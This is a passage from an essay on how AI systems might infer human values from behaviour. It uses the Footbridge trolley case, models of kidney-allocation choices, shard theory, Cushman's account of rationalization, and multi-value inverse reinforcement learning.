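Researchers can also ask people how they reach a decision and build those steps into the observer's model. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or departed in some other way from a weighted sum of the facts. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted the considerations in each patient's favour. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements.

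Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, turned these findings into a model with two steps. A person first edits each fact, for example by ignoring it or reducing it to yes or no, and then combines the edited facts. In its basic form, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

σ(Σᵢ [*h*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ)])

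Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two patients' values for fact *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the editing rule for that fact. The function σ turns a difference in points into a probability, as in the standard preference-learning formula. In a fuller version, one fact can change how a person edits the others.

Editing can reverse a decision. Patient A has one dependent and would gain ten years of life, while patient B has three dependents and would gain eight years. If each dependent counts for 1 point and each year for half a point, B wins by 7 to 6. If the decision-maker instead gives 1 point for having any dependents, regardless of how many, A wins by 6 to 5.

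Cousins and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of 55 people from the two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, then tested it on choices they had held back. The model predicted 90 per cent of these choices correctly in both studies. Logistic regression, which weights and adds the facts, was correct on 90 and 89 per cent. For five simulated decision-makers who used known shortcuts, the model was correct on 89 per cent of choices and logistic regression on 85 per cent.

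For one simulated decision-maker, the fitted curves showed the thresholds the researchers had built in. For one real participant, the curves suggested that a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and that extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The model predicted this participant's choices with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for logistic regression.

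An advantage this small is not good evidence that people follow the steps in the model. A better test would be to show this participant new pairs in which one patient has one dependent and the other has three. If the curve describes how the participant thinks, that difference should hardly affect their choices.

A model of this kind could predict Mina's answers to many versions of Footbridge. But if the points it assigned dropped sharply whenever a plan involved pushing someone to his death, either an aversion or a rule could be the cause. The model could distinguish the two only if some cases used a lever instead of a push, so a researcher would have to suspect the difference before collecting the data.

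### What counts as Mina's values

Suppose the observer has identified why Mina refused to push, and a robot on the bridge now has to act for her in her absence. If she refused only because she doubted the plan, and the robot knows that it will work, her values favour pushing. The same is true if she feared blame and nobody would blame her for what the robot does. If she refused because of a rule, the robot needs to know whether the rule applies only to her or to anyone. If she refused out of aversion, it needs to know whether an aversion counts as a value.

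The things Mina finds rewarding without having learned to, such as food, comfort and company, are poor candidates for her values as a whole. People with much the same innate rewards disagree about Footbridge, and a robot that served only those rewards might do best by giving her a pleasant drug. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) distinguishes reward in this sense, a person's basic response to an experience, from value, which also includes what she expects to follow from it. De Font-Reaulx complains that work on inverse reinforcement learning often confuses the two.

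Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, also separates innate drives from learned wants. He attributes the drives to a "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and learning within a lifetime to a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex. He thinks ideas become attractive or unattractive through learned associations with what the steering subsystem rewards. He gives a large role to innate social drives, including one that makes other people's approval pleasant even when it is only imagined. If he is right, secrecy may not remove Mina's fear of blame, because imagining what people would say may be unpleasant enough to stop her. An observer who saw her refuse in secret could then mistake this fear for a rule.

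Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, also starts from reinforcement. When a toddler drinks juice and enjoys it, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the drink, making them more likely to guide the toddler when juice is nearby. Pope and Turner call such learned influences shards. In their account, a person's values consist of many shards, each of which becomes active in particular situations. Seeing the man might activate a shard against hurting people, and seeing the workers might activate another for rescuing them. Mina's refusal would then show which shard was stronger on the bridge. She might act differently if she could see the workers' faces, whereas seeing them would make no difference if she were following a strict rule.

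Byrnes and shard theory both explain why one reward function may fit a person badly. But shard theory is still mostly informal, and it has a version of the flexible-prior problem, since an observer could explain any choice by adding another shard. To test the theory, the observer would have to say in advance which features of a situation activate which shards.

If stored values count as Mina's values, the robot should share her reluctance to shove people. But a stored value may be out of date, and she may wish she didn't have it. Evans and colleagues mention people who smoke every day while wanting to quit. Counting only the rules she endorses avoids this problem, but she may endorse a rule she never follows, or one she thought of only to explain an aversion.

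Another possibility is to count as Mina's values only what she would accept after careful thought. One way to do this is to seek what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her judgements about cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they agree. Mina might give up the aversion as a quirk, or decide that she had learned something from it about the man's rights. Her conclusion could depend on how much weight she gives her own past acts.

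### Inferring one's own values

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people learn what to value partly by watching what they do. Instinct, habit and social norms produce many acts without any plan. Afterwards, people work out which beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and adopt them. In effect, they apply inverse reinforcement learning to themselves, although Cushman thinks simpler mental processes may approximate the calculation. He calls these beliefs and desires a "useful fiction". They did not cause the act, but adopting them is useful because instincts, habits and norms contain information from evolution, experience and culture that a person may not have in any other form.

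In Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman who avoids this seafood only because of the taboo might infer from her own behaviour that the seafood is dangerous. She could then conclude that she shouldn't feed it to her baby or to someone who is ill.

Mina could reason about her refusal in the same way. Suppose she starts out thinking there is an even chance that she cares about not using people as a means. She would refuse to push 90 per cent of the time if she cares about this, and 30 per cent of the time if she doesn't. After refusing, she should be 75 per cent sure that she cares about it. If her aversion caused the refusal, she is wrong about why she refused. But if she now adopts the principle, she will also refuse to pull the lever next time, which aversion alone would not have made her do. If an observer asked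 for her reason after the first refusal, her answer would be wrong about that choice but would correctly predict the next one.

If Mina knew that she had a strong aversion to shoving, she would expect to refuse about as often whether or not she cared about the principle, so she could not learn from her refusal whether she cared about it. Cushman similarly predicts that someone who jumps away from a rubber snake will probably dismiss the reaction as a false alarm and not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous.

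Experiments suggest that people bring their preferences into line with their choices. In one study, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another, and participants then liked the supposedly chosen destination more. But the average change was only 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann add that attitudes predict later behaviour far better than behaviour predicts later attitudes. Cushman replies that these experiments deliberately use arbitrary choices, from which people have little to learn. That is a fair explanation of the small effect, but his theory still has little direct evidence that useful rationalisation is common or powerful.

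Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think people rationalise mainly to protect their reputation. They point out that people feel less need to justify what they do in private. In one experiment, having to justify a choice made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise and Americans less likely to, in line with what each culture approves of. Altay and Mercier also argue that people stick to the reasons they have given because others would think badly of them if they didn't. Cushman accepts that some rationalisation serves this purpose, but thinks the same or a similar process can also improve people's reasoning.

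If Mina refuses when nobody will ever know, Cushman would still expect her to draw a lesson from her refusal, while Altay and Mercier would expect her to feel little need for one. Researchers could test these predictions by having people make moral choices in private or in public and later giving them new cases to decide in private.

Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach object to Cushman's account of habits in particular. They argue that when a habit works, the person already has the belief and desire that explain it, and when it misfires, there is no useful lesson to learn. Cushman answers that people can form a habit from rewards without learning why the act works, or can forget the reason and keep the habit. That answer seems right about Mina, who may have forgotten all the incidents that taught her to dislike shoving.

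Rationalisation may be useful in Cushman's sense, which is biological fitness, without improving Mina's morals. He leaves it to philosophers to decide whether fitness is the kind of improvement they want. His account also makes it less likely that reflection has a unique result. If Mina first faces the bridge case, refuses to push and adopts a principle against using people, she may later refuse to pull the lever. If she first faces the lever case, pulls it and concludes that saving more lives matters most, she may later push. In either case, she could have consistent principles after careful thought. An observer who wants to know what she would accept on reflection therefore has to specify which experiences and arguments she meets, and in what order.

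### Alternatives to a single reward function

De Font-Reaulx proposes to recover the structure of a person's values, so that an observer can infer some of them from others. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can infer that he would not want one there. For each outcome *o*, his formula adds its value for its own sake, *r*(*o*), to the difference it makes to other things the person values:

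*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σᵢ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

Suppose catching flu is worth −10 to a woman, and she thinks a vaccine will cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The vaccine's impact is then 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, even if she gets nothing else from it. An observer who recorded only that she likes being vaccinated would not know that she would lose interest if she became immune.

In Mina's case, the chance of saving the workers, the man's death and the expected blame are all impacts. The structure separates her doubts and fears from her objection to the act itself, so the robot could identify which objections new information could remove. But it does not distinguish an aversion from a rule, because it puts both into *r*(*o*). De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether a machine should serve what someone wants because of a false belief or what she would want if she knew better. The robot would face this question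 if Mina refused because she wrongly thought the plan would fail.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single reward with several, one for each moral value relevant to a situation. Their method learns both what counts as serving each value and how much weight each person gives it. They tested it on two simulated problems, firefighting and choosing routes through a city. Such a model can represent two people who agree about what harm is but disagree about how much it matters.

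But its agents add up their values by weight, so enough of one value can always outweigh another, as long as it has some weight. Suppose Mina gives equal weight to saving lives and to not harming people, and pushing the man counts as 20 units of harm. She will refuse to push him to save five workers but will do it to save a hundred. If she would refuse however many workers it saved, the model cannot describe her. The model also assumes that people act mainly on their values, so it would count a refusal out of fear of blame as concern for the man unless reputation is one of the values in the model.

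An observer could also learn from a whole community. Nigini Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how altruistic different cultural groups were from their behaviour in an online game. A program that learned from a group's average behaviour acquired some of that group's altruism and applied it in new situations. Averaging reduces the effect of one person's quirks, but it doesn't remove causes that most people share, so the program would also learn the community's prejudices. If nearly everyone in Mina's community refuses to push, the program will learn to refuse too. But if some of them refused from aversion and others because of a rule, it can't infer from their refusals whether to pull a lever.

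In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues questioned whether preferences are the right target. They argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values, and that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. The question would then be what a robot on a public bridge may do, rather than why Mina refused. People who disagree about Footbridge might still agree that no robot should kill a bystander based on one person's inferred values, especially since the decision also affects the man on the bridge.

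This avoids having to settle which of Mina's motives are her values, but only for decisions that a norm covers. A robot that buys her groceries within agreed limits still has to find out what she likes. The people who negotiate the norm will also bring their own aversions, doubts and fears of blame to the discussion. They can at least ask each other for reasons and discuss new cases, which someone who only observes behaviour cannot do.
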